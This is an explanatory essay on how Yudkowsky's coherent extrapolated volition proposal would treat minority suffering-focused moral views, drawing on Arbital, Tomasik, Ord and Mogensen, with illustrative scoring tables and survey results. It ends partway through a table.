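# Minority suffering-focused values in coherent extrapolated volition

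## Extrapolated volition and suffering-focused values

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky published in 2004, is a proposal about what a superintelligent AI should do, assuming people can build one that reliably pursues the goal they give it. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on those wishes to the extent that they agree. Suffering-focused values are moral views on which preventing suffering, above all extreme suffering, takes priority over creating happiness or other goods. Most people do not seem to hold strong forms of these views, and that may still be true of them with more knowledge and thought. An AI following CEV could then neglect something that a few people regard as the most important matter in the world.

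### What a person would want

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains "volition" with an example. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and hands him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Although Fred decided on box A, his volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, was box B, because he would have chosen it had he known where the diamond was.

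Other questions are harder for a person to answer as he is now. Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how hard it would be to explain the answer to him. At a short distance, Fred would agree as soon as someone explained it. At a medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer looked obvious in hindsight. At a long distance, it would baffle him. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what the code of a benevolent AI should contain. He would need years of teaching before he could answer, and he might not recognise the man he would become as himself. But he already has some relevant wishes, since he would not want anyone to build a machine that covered the solar system with paperclips.

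The extrapolation can also fail to give a clear answer. A person's future wishes may be unpredictable, which Yudkowsky calls spread, or they may contradict one another, which he calls muddle.

### The clauses of the definition

The 2004 definition extends the idea from Fred to humankind. The AI is meant to work out what people would wish for if they "knew more, thought faster", were more like the people they want to be, and "had grown up farther together".

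The diamond example illustrates knowing more. Thinking faster applies when a person has the facts but has not worked through them. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, see a simpler way and prefer it. Yudkowsky also uses "thinking faster" to include thinking better.

Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about the people we wish we were with Fred, who decides to murder Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact, Fred hates Steve, and his stated reason is a rationalisation. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he hated less, he would look back on the plan in horror. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, the clause would correct someone who neglects suffering and wishes they did not, but it gives no basis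 for correcting someone who is content with their indifference.

Growing up together, for Yudkowsky, means that the AI has to predict how people would argue with and influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone. He wants this partly so that the result reflects the social forces that make people kinder. A minority's moral concern might spread through this imagined conversation, or it might equally fade.

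The remaining clauses of the definition concern how the AI should act on the extrapolated wishes of billions of people. Where the extrapolation "diverges" because humanity's course depends on choices people have not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. It should act where wishes "cohere rather than interfere", meaning that many people strongly agree and few strongly object. This is not a simple majority vote, since the strength of a wish counts as well as the number of people who share it. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to become raw material for paperclips, while people may never agree on pizza toppings, however much they reflect. The AI should therefore prevent people from being turned into paperclips but not interfere with their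 choice of toppings.

The last two phrases apply people's wishes to the procedure itself. The AI should extrapolate people as they would wish, leaving out desires they would not want counted. It should also interpret the result as they would wish, even if that means rewriting or scrapping the procedure.

The restatement also limits CEV to the wishes of currently existing humans. Animals, the dead and minds that do not yet exist are not included, although the people who are included may care about them. On Arbital, CEV is also no longer a task for the first powerful AI that anyone builds, because it is too complicated. At best, a project might agree to use it for a second such AI.

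### Why the programmers write in no moral conclusions

Yudkowsky calls CEV an initial dynamic, the first procedure the AI runs, which is meant to determine what people would want in its place. That might be a better way of extrapolating wishes, a legislature, a constitution or no AI at all. Some procedure has to come first, so the programmers cannot avoid choosing one, but they can try to choose one that later selves can correct.

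A superintelligence built around a fixed moral code would lock in its programmers' mistakes. In an example on Arbital, ancient Greeks who built one around their own values would have aimed it at glorious deaths in battle, and nobody could have persuaded it to stop afterwards. Present-day programmers have no guarantee of being wiser. Their list of values would also be too short. Human beings have hundreds of drives, and a machine that served only ten would override the others, for instance by taking away people's liberty to keep them from harm.

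Yudkowsky also argues from fairness that programmers have no claim to a larger vote than anyone else, and that if they wrote their own morality into the AI, everyone who disagreed would have a motive to fight over who builds it. People can agree on a question more easily than on its answer. Two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron would each object to giving an AI the other's figure, and neither would be happy with a figure halfway between, but they could still agree to let the AI weigh the evidence. Anthropic expresses a related worry in its guidance for its Claude models. The company would rather start from a world with diverse powers than from a centralised one, even one built on values that appeal to it today, because it is uncertain what is good in the long run and cares about a fair process.

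Because of this restraint, people who think that certain suffering must never occur cannot ask the programmers to write in a ban on torture. The ban has to come from what people turn out to want. When a correspondent pressed Yudkowsky about inalienable rights, he guessed that the successor to the initial dynamic would contain a bill of rights, but he refused to put one in himself because he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

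A result under CEV does not settle what is right. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* sets out a separate theory, in which asking what is right means asking where your own way of deciding would lead if you knew more and reasoned better. CEV is a target for a machine and combines everyone's wishes, so its result may differ from what any one person would conclude. Yudkowsky accepts this, and he neither treats CEV as a moral authority nor sees a duty to change his opinions when they differ from its output. A suffering-focused person can therefore reason well, see their values lose out under CEV, and still have grounds to think the outcome terrible.

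### The family of suffering-focused views

In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) uses the title phrase for views that give special priority to reducing suffering. He defines suffering as a state that feels bad overall, which excludes a passing ache in a pleasant hour. People who hold these views share that priority but disagree, sometimes sharply, about what, if anything, could justify an exception to it.

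Strict negative utilitarianism, the most austere position, holds that only the reduction of suffering matters. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord argues against it by imagining a utopia full of love and joy, without any pain, whose inhabitants are about to lose nearly all their happiness. They will not suffer, but they will be left with only muzak and potatoes. A strict negative utilitarian has no reason to prevent the loss. A slightly softer version lets happiness break ties, but its adherents would still have to bring about the world of muzak and potatoes if that spared one person the prick of a rose thorn. R. N. Smart raised an older objection, that painlessly ending all life would reduce suffering to zero. Defenders dispute whether anything so drastic follows in practice, but the objection at least explains why other people would hesitate to let a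 strict negative utilitarian act unchecked.

A second group accepts that happiness can make up for small pains but denies that it can make up for the worst ones. The usual illustration is Ursula Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", in which a city's happiness depends on the misery of one child in a locked room. Mogensen (2022) states the view precisely in *The weight of suffering*: there is some level of lifetime suffering so severe that, for any existing population X and any group Y of people with good lives, however large and happy, X alone is better than X together with Y and a single life at that level.

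Mogensen derives this from two premises that many people find plausible taken separately:

- Enough lives that are just barely not worth living can outweigh any number of excellent lives.
- Some population of lives in torment is worse than any number of lives that are just barely not worth living.

Under some standard assumptions about ranking populations, the second premise can be reduced to a claim about a single life in torment. Adding many excellent lives along with enough slightly bad ones makes things worse overall. Replacing all the slightly bad lives with one life in torment makes things worse still, so the excellent lives do not compensate for that life. Mogensen does not claim that this conclusion is true, and he doubts that Omelas supports it. He suspects that readers recoil because the citizens wrong the child by using it. His own reaction fades when he imagines that the child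 lives in a distant country and the city's joy no longer depends on the child's misery.

Ord's main objection to such thresholds is about continuity. Pains can be ordered from agony down to a pinprick, with each barely distinguishable from the next. If every step down is only finitely less bad, agony is only finitely worse than a pinprick, and enough happiness can outweigh it. Anyone who believes in a threshold must therefore accept a sudden jump in badness somewhere in the sequence. That is a real drawback, but Mogensen's second premise already contains a jump of this kind, and plenty of people who have never heard of negative utilitarianism would find that premise hard to give up. It is not obvious that further reflection would lead everyone to the same view.

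Some people reject the idea that happiness has positive value of its own. Ajantaival (2024) calls such views minimalist and sums them up in the phrase "the less this, the better". Tranquilists seek to minimise craving, Epicureans disturbance, and antifrustrationists unsatisfied preferences. Happiness is still important on these views because it can relieve or prevent these troubles. But if a sealed box had no effect on anything outside it, minimalists would hold that no amount of bliss inside could make its existence good, and that bliss in one box could not offset agony in another. Ajantaival stresses that one can combine this claim about value with rights, duties or rules against killing, which a strict negative utilitarian would respect only as means to less suffering.

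The mildest suffering-focused views only give suffering more weight than happiness. If suffering counts ten times as much, 60 units of happiness would justify 5 units of suffering, but 10 would not, because the suffering counts as 50. Ord objects that happiness and suffering have no common scale on which to set such a weight, except how much each contributes to a person's wellbeing. On that scale, the weighting view condemns some trades that leave everybody better off. Philosophers have still defended the view. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* lists Jamie Mayerfeld, and Gustaf Arrhenius with Krister Bykvist, among those close to it.

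### One future, different verdicts

Vinding asks readers to imagine a future population of 10^32 people, of whom 99.999999 per cent live extremely happy lives. The other 10^24, about one for every 100 million happy people, live lives full of extreme suffering. Assuming the new lives affect nobody else, we can compare creating these people with creating none of them, and then vary the worst thing that happens to anyone.

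| View | One in 100 million lives in torment | Nothing worse than a pinprick | No suffering of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Worse than creating no one | Worse | Equally good |
| Some suffering too severe to outweigh | Worse | Better | Better |
| No independent positive value | Worse | Worse | Equally good |
| Suffering weighted more heavily | Better, unless the weight is enormous | Better | Better |

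For the bottom left entry, suppose that a life in torment is, before any weighting, 1,000 times as bad as a happy life is good, and that there are 100 million happy lives for each one in torment. This future is good on balance unless suffering counts at least 100,000 times as much as happiness. A person who gives suffering ten or even a thousand times the weight of happiness would therefore approve of it, even though it contains torture.

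The strict and minimalist rows match only because the table omits anything that isn't felt. Unlike a strict negative utilitarian, an antifrustrationist would find fault with a painless future in which people die before finishing what they cared about.

These differences matter for judging any procedure meant to respect suffering-focused values. A firm ban on torture would satisfy most people who believe in a threshold, if it covered all suffering above their threshold. A strict negative utilitarian would still object to the remaining pinpricks. Reducing the torment a thousandfold, to one life in 100 billion, would be a great improvement on every row. But it would still leave 10^21 people in a condition that believers in a threshold think nothing elsewhere can make up for.

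Suppose the AI has finished extrapolating a hundred people. Ninety-five want the vast future or do not mind what it contains, and five hold that nothing could make up for the torment in it. Neither group has missed a fact or an argument, because the extrapolation has supplied them. Yudkowsky once imagined himself in the minority, as one of the 5 per cent whose philosophy works out to pure libertarianism, and he shrugged it off as "better than being dead". A person who thinks some lives are worse than no life at all cannot give that reply on behalf of the people who would have to live them. What happens to a view that 5 people in 100 still hold after ideal reflection?

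## How the coherence rule treats a minority

In his 2004 paper on CEV, Yudkowsky sets out rules that let a small group, such as five people in a hundred, stop something a much larger group wants if the small group's wishes are firm and the large group's are not. The rules also make it easier to stop things than to start them. Both features should help people who mainly want to prevent certain things. But Yudkowsky gives no formula, partly withdraws the rules later in the paper, and does not settle what the AI should do when neither side gets its way.

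### What raises and lowers coherence

Coherence is a matter of degree and depends on how many people are on each side and how strong their wishes are. Both strong emotion and a settled philosophy add to that strength. People who do not care either way count on neither side, so if 5 people in 100 want to prevent torture and the other 95 have no opinion, the 5 face no opposition.

Spread weakens a wish because the AI cannot predict whether the person would hold it after reflection. A woman who has never thought about whether happiness can make up for agony might conclude that it can in half of the ways her reflection could go, and that it cannot in the other half. The AI cannot count her firmly on either side, and Yudkowsky wants it to work with the whole range of possibilities instead of picking one.

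A wish counts for less when the person contradicts herself, which Yudkowsky calls muddle. His example is someone who won't want a banana if she gets one and will complain if she doesn't get one. Attitudes to farm animals could also be muddled, since a person may hate the thought of animals suffering and also resent any measure that would end it. Her opposition to such measures would count for less than clear opposition.

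Distance, the difficulty of explaining a wish to the person as she is now, matters more when the wish is for the AI to do something than when it is for the AI to prevent something. Yudkowsky imagines that our remote future selves have an 80 per cent chance of valuing cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could follow. He thinks this may be a poor reason to fill present-day lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have. By the same reasoning, a suffering-focused conclusion that most people would reach only after very long reflection could justify preventing some actions well before it could justify taking any. But the cheesecake rule protects things that already exist. If those future selves were as likely to treasure untouched wilderness, the AI would have a reason to leave the wilderness alone, even though animals are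 starving there.

Suffering-focused people should do well on strength, at least, because many of them feel strongly and have a settled philosophy. The same is true of some of their opponents, who may think, for example, that a galaxy full of happy people is the greatest good within reach.

### A firm tenth against a muddled majority

Yudkowsky gives one numerical example, in which the 10 per cent of humanity who are strongly and clearly against something might prevail over the 60 per cent who have a weak and muddled preference for it. He does not mention the remaining 30 per cent, who presumably do not care.

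Since he gives no formula, the scoring model below is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Take a population of 100. Give each person's wish a strength from 0 to 10 and a clarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means no muddle or spread. Multiply the two for each person and add up the results on each side. Then:

score = support − 2 × opposition

The 2 stands for Yudkowsky's remark that countering coherence should be easier than creating it. He does not say how much easier.

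If the 60 people have strength 2 and clarity 0.5, their support comes to 60. If the 10 have strength 8 and clarity 1, their opposition comes to 80, which is doubled to 160. The score is −100, so the AI does not act. Even without the doubling, the score would be −20.

Suppose the 60 keep their mild preference but become clear about it. Support rises to 120 and the score to −40, so the minority still prevails. If the 60 also come to care twice as much, support reaches 240 and the score is 80, so the minority loses even though its own feelings haven't changed. This makes the 60/10 case less reassuring, because extrapolation should remove much of the majority's confusion as people learn more and think longer. The case depends on a majority that is still confused after the AI has idealised it, and it is hard to say how common such majorities would be.

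The smaller the minority, the more strongly its members have to care. For 10 people to hold off 60 in this model, each of them has to care more than three times as much as each member of the majority, after allowing for clarity. For 5 against 95 the ratio is 9.5, and for 1 against 99 it is nearly 50. Someone who believes that nothing can make up for torment might reply that she cares infinitely more about torment than other people care about their plans. The 2004 rules do not address whether any procedure should accept such a claim, which is a general problem in weighing strength of preference across a population.

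Still, the minority does far better under the coherence rule than it would under majority rule. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an analysis of what various proposed AIs would do if they worked as intended, considers an AI that follows the Condorcet criterion, always picking the option that would beat every other in a one-on-one vote. If 51 per cent of people agreed about everything and had even a slight preference for the AI to hurt the other 49 per cent as badly as it could, it would do so. In ordinary politics, a majority would drop such a weak preference because persecution can lead to civil war, but a powerful enough AI removes that risk. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* gives a similar warning about versions of CEV in which a majority that votes together is certain to win. In the scoring model, by contrast, 51 people with strength 1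 against 49 with strength 10 produce a score of −929.

### Why "no" needs less agreement than "yes"

Yudkowsky uses "influence" to mean what the AI does to serve coherent wishes. The AI needs less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of possible futures than to guide humanity into such a range. As the range people want to avoid gets narrower, the AI needs less agreement and may heed warnings from more distant future selves.

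The scoring model can set a bar that the score has to clear, say 20 for preventing something narrow and 300 for steering humanity into a narrow range of futures. If 95 people want the AI to steer towards a vast future and nobody objects, the average strength of their wish has to be about 3.2. If 5 people object with full strength and clarity, it has to be about 4.2, so their opposition makes a difference, but not a large one.

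The more important case for suffering-focused people is a ban. In the table, 5 out of 100 people demand one, again with full strength and clarity.

| Demand of the 5 | View of the other 95 | Score | Bar | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may create minds in order to torture them | No opinion | 50 | 20 | Ban |
| Nobody may create minds in order to torture them | Slight objection (strength 0.2) | 12 | 20 | No ban |
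| No suffering of any kind | No opinion | 50 | 300 | No ban |
| No suffering of any kind | Moderate objection (strength 3) | −520 | 300 | No ban |

A ban on all suffering needs the higher level of agreement because it rules out almost every possible future, which amounts to steering toward the few that remain. A strict negative utilitarian would therefore fail to get this ban even if nobody else had a view on it. Other people probably would have a view, since many want lives that include hard effort, risk and love for people they may lose, and would not want an AI to take these away.

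The ban on torture looks much safer if the other 95 don't object, but it fails if they care even a fiftieth as much as the minority does, perhaps because they dislike having the AI inspect their computers. The doubling that protects a minority from the majority's plans also helps the majority block the minority's bans.

Yudkowsky can also be read as treating the wish for a ban as a "no", since he wants the AI to be conservative about saying "yes" and to "listen carefully for 'no'". The doubling would then go to the people who want something prevented, so the 5 would count for 100 against the majority's 19, and the ban would pass easily. His remark that preventing things takes less influence supports this reading. His remark that countering coherence should be easier supports the first one, since a group that objects to a ban is also countering a coherent wish. He does not say which reading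 he intends, and whether a small minority's ban passes could depend on it.

The wording of a ban also affects how narrow it is. A rule against creating minds in order to torture them would leave nearly everything that people care about untouched. A rule that no life anywhere may ever fall into extreme suffering would be much broader. In the vast future Vinding describes, following this rule might mean giving up large populations altogether, which would exclude most of the futures in which humanity spreads beyond Earth. Yudkowsky offers no way to measure how wide a range of futures is. People who think nothing can make up for torment want the broader rule, but they are more likely to get the one against deliberate torture.

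A ban on torture might attract support from well beyond the suffering-focused minority. Asked why wishes would cohere at all, Yudkowsky points out that hatreds tend to cancel. Israelis who hate Palestinians and Palestinians who hate Israelis pull in opposite directions, whereas Gandhi and Martin Luther King loved everyone, so their wishes add up like the photons in a laser. If most people have at least a little goodwill towards strangers, it adds up to a strong objection to torturing them. The argument is weaker for beings most people don't care about, such as insects or some kinds of digital mind, because people who are indifferent to these beings would add nothing to others' concern for them, though they wouldn't cancel it either.

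### A win strong enough to rewrite the rules

Yudkowsky changed his mind about the status of these rules before he finished the paper, and he left both the rules and the correction in the text. He had confused describing a good world for people to live in under CEV's protection, which he calls a "Nice Place to Live", with describing the initial dynamic, which people might soon replace. He decided that the rules about coherence and influence belonged mainly to the Nice Place to Live.

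His reason was that the coherence rules could make the initial dynamic too hard to change. A procedure based on always seeking compromise is hard to remove, because people would have to compromise over whether to remove it. He accepted compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules. A sufficiently strong win might therefore have to be able to rewrite the whole procedure without anything like a political bargain. The coherence rules could still be part of the initial dynamic, but only if they did not require unrealistic unanimity before people could move to something better.

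A minority's firm "no" might count for a great deal in a dispute about what the AI should do next, but for much less when people choose the system that will settle every later dispute, which is when the minority most needs protection.

Yudkowsky gives no figure for what counts as a sufficiently strong win. Elsewhere in the paper, he imagines an approximate extrapolation that gives 99 per cent confidence that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on some proposition, and he suggests that this might be enough for writing the successor. He was discussing how precise the extrapolation has to be, so it would be unfair to treat the number as a threshold. But about a fifth of humanity would not agree in this example, and an estimate of how many people agree does not measure how strongly the others object.

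A rough extrapolation could also overlook a small group. Yudkowsky wants to approximate the volition of a population, and he allows that most of the fine detail about individuals may not matter, either because it is unpredictable or because too few other people share it. He would enjoy knowing that the AI had taken his own choices into account, but he guesses that CEV could work without this. A view that 5 per cent of people hold is closer to an individual quirk than a view that 80 per cent hold is.

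### When the majority permits torture

Yudkowsky also considered the possibility that a majority might use its power badly. He imagined that only 20 per cent of people are kind, or would become kind after extrapolation. He chose that figure because so small a share could still account for all the famous acts of kindness that people retell. Selfishness would keep the other 80 per cent from voting for their own misery. But they might, at no loss to themselves, vote for a rule that lets anyone with computing power do anything they want with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them.

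The selfish 80 per cent need not want anyone tortured, as long as they do not mind it. They could also remove the 20 per cent from the extrapolation base, or ensure that the 20 per cent grew up selfish too. "As I currently construe CEV, this is a real possibility", Yudkowsky writes. He thinks it unlikely that most people have no wish to be better than they are, but he calls the intuition behind this "worthless reasoning". He still refuses to change the initial dynamic to exclude the scenario, because any such change adds complexity and the risk of error, and might rule out something that made more sense than the programmers realised. Apart from an off switch, which a person he calls the Last Judge might hold, nothing in his proposal guarantees that the scenario will not happen.

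The original coherence rules might have stopped the AI from adopting the permissive rule. Suppose that the 80 want to be free to use their computers as they like, with strength 3, and the 20 object with strength 10. Support is 240 and doubled opposition is 400, so the permissive rule fails with a score of −160. But a ban on torture also fails, with support of 200 and doubled opposition of 480. The AI then adopts neither rule. By blocking the ban, the majority has still left anyone with enough computing power free to do what the permissive rule would have allowed.

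The ban would pass with 160 on the reading that gives the doubling to whoever wants something prevented. It would also pass on the stricter reading if the majority's average strength were 1 instead of 3. The result therefore depends heavily on how much people would value the freedom to make others suffer, and Arbital is fairly optimistic on this point. Its main example is that most people would probably have little to gain from hurting animals once a superintelligence exists, so a small group that strongly objects, such as vegans, should be able to prevent it without seizing control of the AI.

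The same article describes a harder version of the 80/20 case, in which 90 per cent of people are selfish at the core and no reasonable method of extrapolation would change that. They want to become "God-Emperors" in a world where they have rights themselves but may create artificial people and hurt them. They value this so highly that they override the minority even under a procedure that gives it a fair share of bargaining power.

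Most people are presumably closer to Arbital's hopeful picture than to the God-Emperors. But a majority could cause a great deal of suffering without wanting any. They might strongly want to settle other galaxies, or to run detailed simulations without supervision, and accept extreme suffering as a rare side effect. They would then resist a ban on that suffering as strongly as they wanted the galaxies or simulations, unless the AI could provide these without the suffering.

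A firm 5 per cent should not always win. Yudkowsky considers people who believe in individual rights so strongly that they would give every infant a private universe in which to follow its own wishes. An infant does not want to become an adult, so this could stop it from growing up and leave its parents bereft. He expects most people would refuse, and he agrees with them, although he admits he could be wrong. A rule that let every firm minority have its way would also give power to this one.

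### What the AI does when wishes do not cohere

Suspension is the most cautious response in the 2004 paper. If spread and muddle make the extrapolation too chaotic, the young AI must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way, so that the failure is visible and safe. But disagreement alone does not make the extrapolation chaotic. In the 80/20 case, the AI can know exactly what everyone wants and how much they want it, so nothing would trigger this safeguard. Even if something did, an AI that had shut down could not protect anyone.

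The AI may also search a little further for agreement before it gives up. Yudkowsky would accept a rule that it extrapolate far enough for people's medium-distance wishes to cohere, as long as those wishes do not conflict with long-distance vetoes. If that fails, it could try the steps in a different order. He keeps the search short so that nobody can use it to find a result they already favour. Even a short search could disadvantage a minority, because an AI that stops as soon as most people agree might stop before a concern held by only a few has had time to spread.

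Another response is to keep options open. In an undated remark, Yudkowsky says that the AI should act only on the coherent parts of the extrapolated volition. Where reflection could settle in several different places, he says the AI should "hold satisficing avenues open", meaning avenues that are good enough even if they are not the best, without deciding between them.

To keep options open, the AI may have to stop people from closing them. It might have reason to delay the irreversible settlement of other galaxies until people had decided what to allow there, and many suffering-focused people would welcome the delay. It also would not permit the painless end of all life, which strict negative utilitarians might prefer, because that would close off more options than anything else. However, some futures that most people consider good enough may include torture, and the AI would keep those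 available too. Nobody could later undo what people or animals suffered during the delay.

Arbital advises ignoring the places where wishes do not cohere, provided that they cohere elsewhere. If they cohere nowhere, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate. Ignoring disagreement about pizza toppings is harmless because each person can choose their own without making anyone else suffer. With torture, the owner of the computer makes the choice and someone else suffers.

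Another of Arbital's examples suggests a better approach. In it, you can bring only one kind of juice to two people who want different kinds. If there is no juice they would both like, you look for one that one person likes and the other does not mind, and toss a coin if you have to. By the same reasoning, an AI should enforce a ban that some people badly want and the rest do not mind. The difficulty returns when the rest do mind, because a coin toss would give the victims of torture only a one in two chance of being spared.

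How much is left to the default depends on how far people's extrapolated wishes agree. *SIAI CV critique* objects that humanity's wishes would probably fail to converge, so the proposal would have no real effect on the future. That seems too sweeping, since even bitter opponents usually agree that they would rather not starve or be turned into paperclips. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* argues more selectively. A fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a total utilitarian may all treat their neighbours in much the same way, but if each redesigned the universe, the result would almost always be hell for the others. Their behaviour is similar because everyday life and other people constrain it, but nothing constrains their ideals. Extrapolation relies heavily on those ideals because it makes people more like who they wish they were, so agreement becomes harder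 the further it goes.

One reply to the post was that the AI would work out how people would respond to concrete situations they expected to live through, rather than ask them about grand ideals, and that this should remove many ideological differences. The reply is persuasive about disagreements over slogans but less so about the moral disagreement at issue here, since two people could picture the same life of torment in full detail and still disagree about whether a billion happy lives could make up for it. If people disagree in this way, the AI might have clear instructions about how neighbours should treat one another but none about how many new people to create, or at what risk to the unluckiest of them.

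The post itself suggests combining people's wishes first and extrapolating the result afterwards, which might make agreement easier to reach. But the AI would be combining the wishes while suffering-focused values were still rare, before further thought had given more people a chance to adopt them.

### Why inaction is not neutral

In online debates about CEV, critics objected that an AI which stays neutral about a minority's fate leaves the majority free to decide it. Suppose that 80 per cent of people want to kill the other 20 per cent, even after extrapolation. Because people do not all agree on whether the killing should happen, the AI neither helps nor interferes, and the killing goes ahead. Whether non-interference is good for a group depends on how well the group can already defend itself.

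Some defenders of CEV answered that people who knew more would mostly lose the desire to kill one another. Others thought the AI might protect minorities as a side effect of doing something else. Yudkowsky's description of a good world gives an idea of how this could work. He suggests that CEV should choose a few background rules that would affect everyone the way features of nature, such as ageing, do now. If one of these rules made it impossible to hold another being in agony, the AI would not need to take a side in each dispute.

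One defender accepted the critics' conclusion. He argued that if two groups still disagree after the best possible reflection, the AI has no moral grounds for imposing one group's values on the other, and non-interference is the least bad choice. This has some appeal when CEV counts the wishes of both groups, as in the killing example, where the extrapolated wishes of the 20 per cent would count strongly against the killing. But animals and future artificial minds are not in CEV's extrapolation base. If 5 per cent of people object on their behalf, CEV counts only the wishes of those people and not those of the beings who would suffer, who may be far more numerous.

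The critics also doubted that the AI could stand aside. To remain in charge, it would have to stop anyone else from building a rival powerful enough to replace it, including people who wanted to build an AI that would rescue the victims. So the AI could be unwilling to prevent the torture and also, in effect, keep others from preventing it.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets* argues that the AI could not avoid taking sides by doing only what makes nobody worse off. In a group as large as humanity, everything a powerful AI might do, including doing nothing, makes things worse for someone. On this argument, no default could have everyone's consent, so whoever chooses one has to decide whose losses to accept.

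Inaction also leaves existing suffering in place. Wild animals starve, freeze, die of disease and are eaten alive by parasites, as they were long before people existed. A ban on cruelty would do little about this suffering, because most of it isn't caused by anyone being cruel. To reduce it, the AI would have to feed or treat enormous numbers of animals, limit how many are born, or redesign whole ecosystems. These are specific, positive changes to the world, for which Yudkowsky requires the most agreement. If five people in a hundred wanted such a change as strongly as possible, it would score 50 in the scoring model, short of the required 300, even before counting objections from people who love wild places.

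Yudkowsky hopes that CEV will give humanity emergency first aid and leave the rest to people, and he expects agreement to be most likely where the need is most obvious. To someone who cares about wild animals as much as about humans, their suffering may be the largest emergency. Many other people do not see it as an emergency. If people later wanted to take wild animals to other planets, the same five objectors would be asking the AI to prevent one new project, and would have a much better chance of stopping it than of changing anything on Earth.

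## Whether reflection would make suffering-focused values more common

If further thought led most people to give suffering special priority, CEV would serve that priority along with everything else humanity wanted, and suffering-focused people would need no protection from the majority. They have a problem only if their view is still a minority view after extrapolation. Nobody can run the extrapolation to find out, but there is some evidence about people's current values and some argument about how reflection would change them.

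### Tomasik's case for pessimism

In *CEV: a utilitarian critique* (2013), Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argues that CEV might not prevent the suffering of wild animals or of minds in computer simulations, even if that suffering is very bad. He was responding to people who had read about CEV and often asked him whether it would lead to the right outcome anyway. He would welcome a reasonable extrapolation of his own values, but humanity's values differ from his. Some people, he writes, want to spread life through the universe however much of it suffers, and some want to keep nature free from human interference. Some believe that members of other religions, or sinful children, should burn for ever. Others would create new universes in a laboratory because it would be cool, and some think the world ought to retain a certain amount of suffering.

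Tomasik hoped that some of these wishes would fade once people learned what they implied. The wish for hellfire looks like a good candidate, since it usually depends on beliefs about God that an AI could check. He expected other wishes to survive, and he compared them to opinions about abortion. Non-religious people who have thought long and hard about abortion still disagree about whether it is wrong. He concluded that some human intuitions conflict irreconcilably. The example shows that careful thought often fails to produce agreement, but it doesn't establish whether people would still disagree after far more thought than anyone has managed. People who expect agreement at that point have no better evidence.

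He also doubted that extrapolation has a single result. Evolution and upbringing have left each person with many fragmentary intuitions, and procedures that happened to emphasize different ones might produce quite different values.

Tomasik added that CEV could even be bad on balance by his values. It might reduce the chance of a runaway AI that turns everything into paperclips, and a paperclip future might contain far less suffering than one directed by humanity's extrapolated values, though he allowed that it might not. The comparison favours paperclips only for someone who gives little weight to the happiness lost. One commenter warned readers who were not close to negative utilitarianism to be careful with Tomasik's policy advice.

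### Sympathy for animals is a different thing

Several people replied that the wishes on Tomasik's list are weaker than they look. They pointed out that hardly anyone values animal suffering for its own sake, and that a superintelligence could supply hamburgers without it. A commenter on Tomasik's critique made a similar point about religious torment, saying that those who want it for others want it much less than the victims want to avoid it. The same commenter noted that the public that buys factory-farmed meat also supports laws against cruelty to animals. This suggests that people already care about animals, but that cost and distance keep them from acting on that concern.

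The wish to preserve nature is harder to change. It is partly practical, because removing the predators from a forest would let the herbivores multiply and strip the vegetation, and the whole system might collapse. A superintelligence could perhaps prevent that, which would remove this objection. But some environmental philosophers, such as Ned Hettinger, hold that respect for nature includes respect for the painful killing in it, and they have clearly thought about the pain. Tomasik observed in 2013 that hundreds of organisations worked to preserve the environment and practically none to reduce the suffering of wild animals.

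As evidence that reflection increases concern for animals, the commenter cited a 2012 survey of readers of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well, in which 12.4 per cent were vegetarian. Tomasik thought that was about normal for an elite university, and the commenter conceded that wealth might partly explain it. People who join such a forum may also have been unusually utilitarian before they arrived. The historical evidence is also unclear. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on whether humanity will find and pursue what is good, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that factory farming did not exist in 1900 and that people now slaughter more than 70 billion factory-farmed land animals. They suggest that much past moral progress came about because mistreated groups campaigned for themselves, which chickens cannot do. Extrapolation might increase concern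 for animals even where history has not, because it would give people the relevant facts whether or not anyone campaigned.

The commenter pointed out that even if concern for animals did become nearly universal, Tomasik would still be in a minority. His view that suffering matters so much more than happiness was rarer than his view that animals, even insects, matter. Tomasik agreed. A person can give a hen's pain the same weight as a human's and still think that enough happy hens make up for one in agony. A world of such people would abolish factory farms, and might then fill other planets with animals whose lives were good on average.

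### How people weigh suffering against happiness today

For a study in *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 474 Americans who take paid online surveys how much happiness it takes to outweigh suffering. Some participants imagined a world of 1,000 people, each either extremely happy, with a feeling like falling in love, or extremely unhappy, with a feeling like being tortured. They then said what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed than not. Their average answer was about 76 per cent, or roughly three happy people for each person in torment. The rest answered the same question about the share of time that everyone spent happy, and their average was 75 per cent.

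These participants may simply have thought that torture is more intense than falling in love, so the researchers gave another 356 people a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss) and varied whether the happiness and suffering were extreme or mild. They told a further 278 people that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, so that an hour of each would add up to an experience that was neither good nor bad.

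| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| As if falling in love | As if under torture | 76% | 3.1 |
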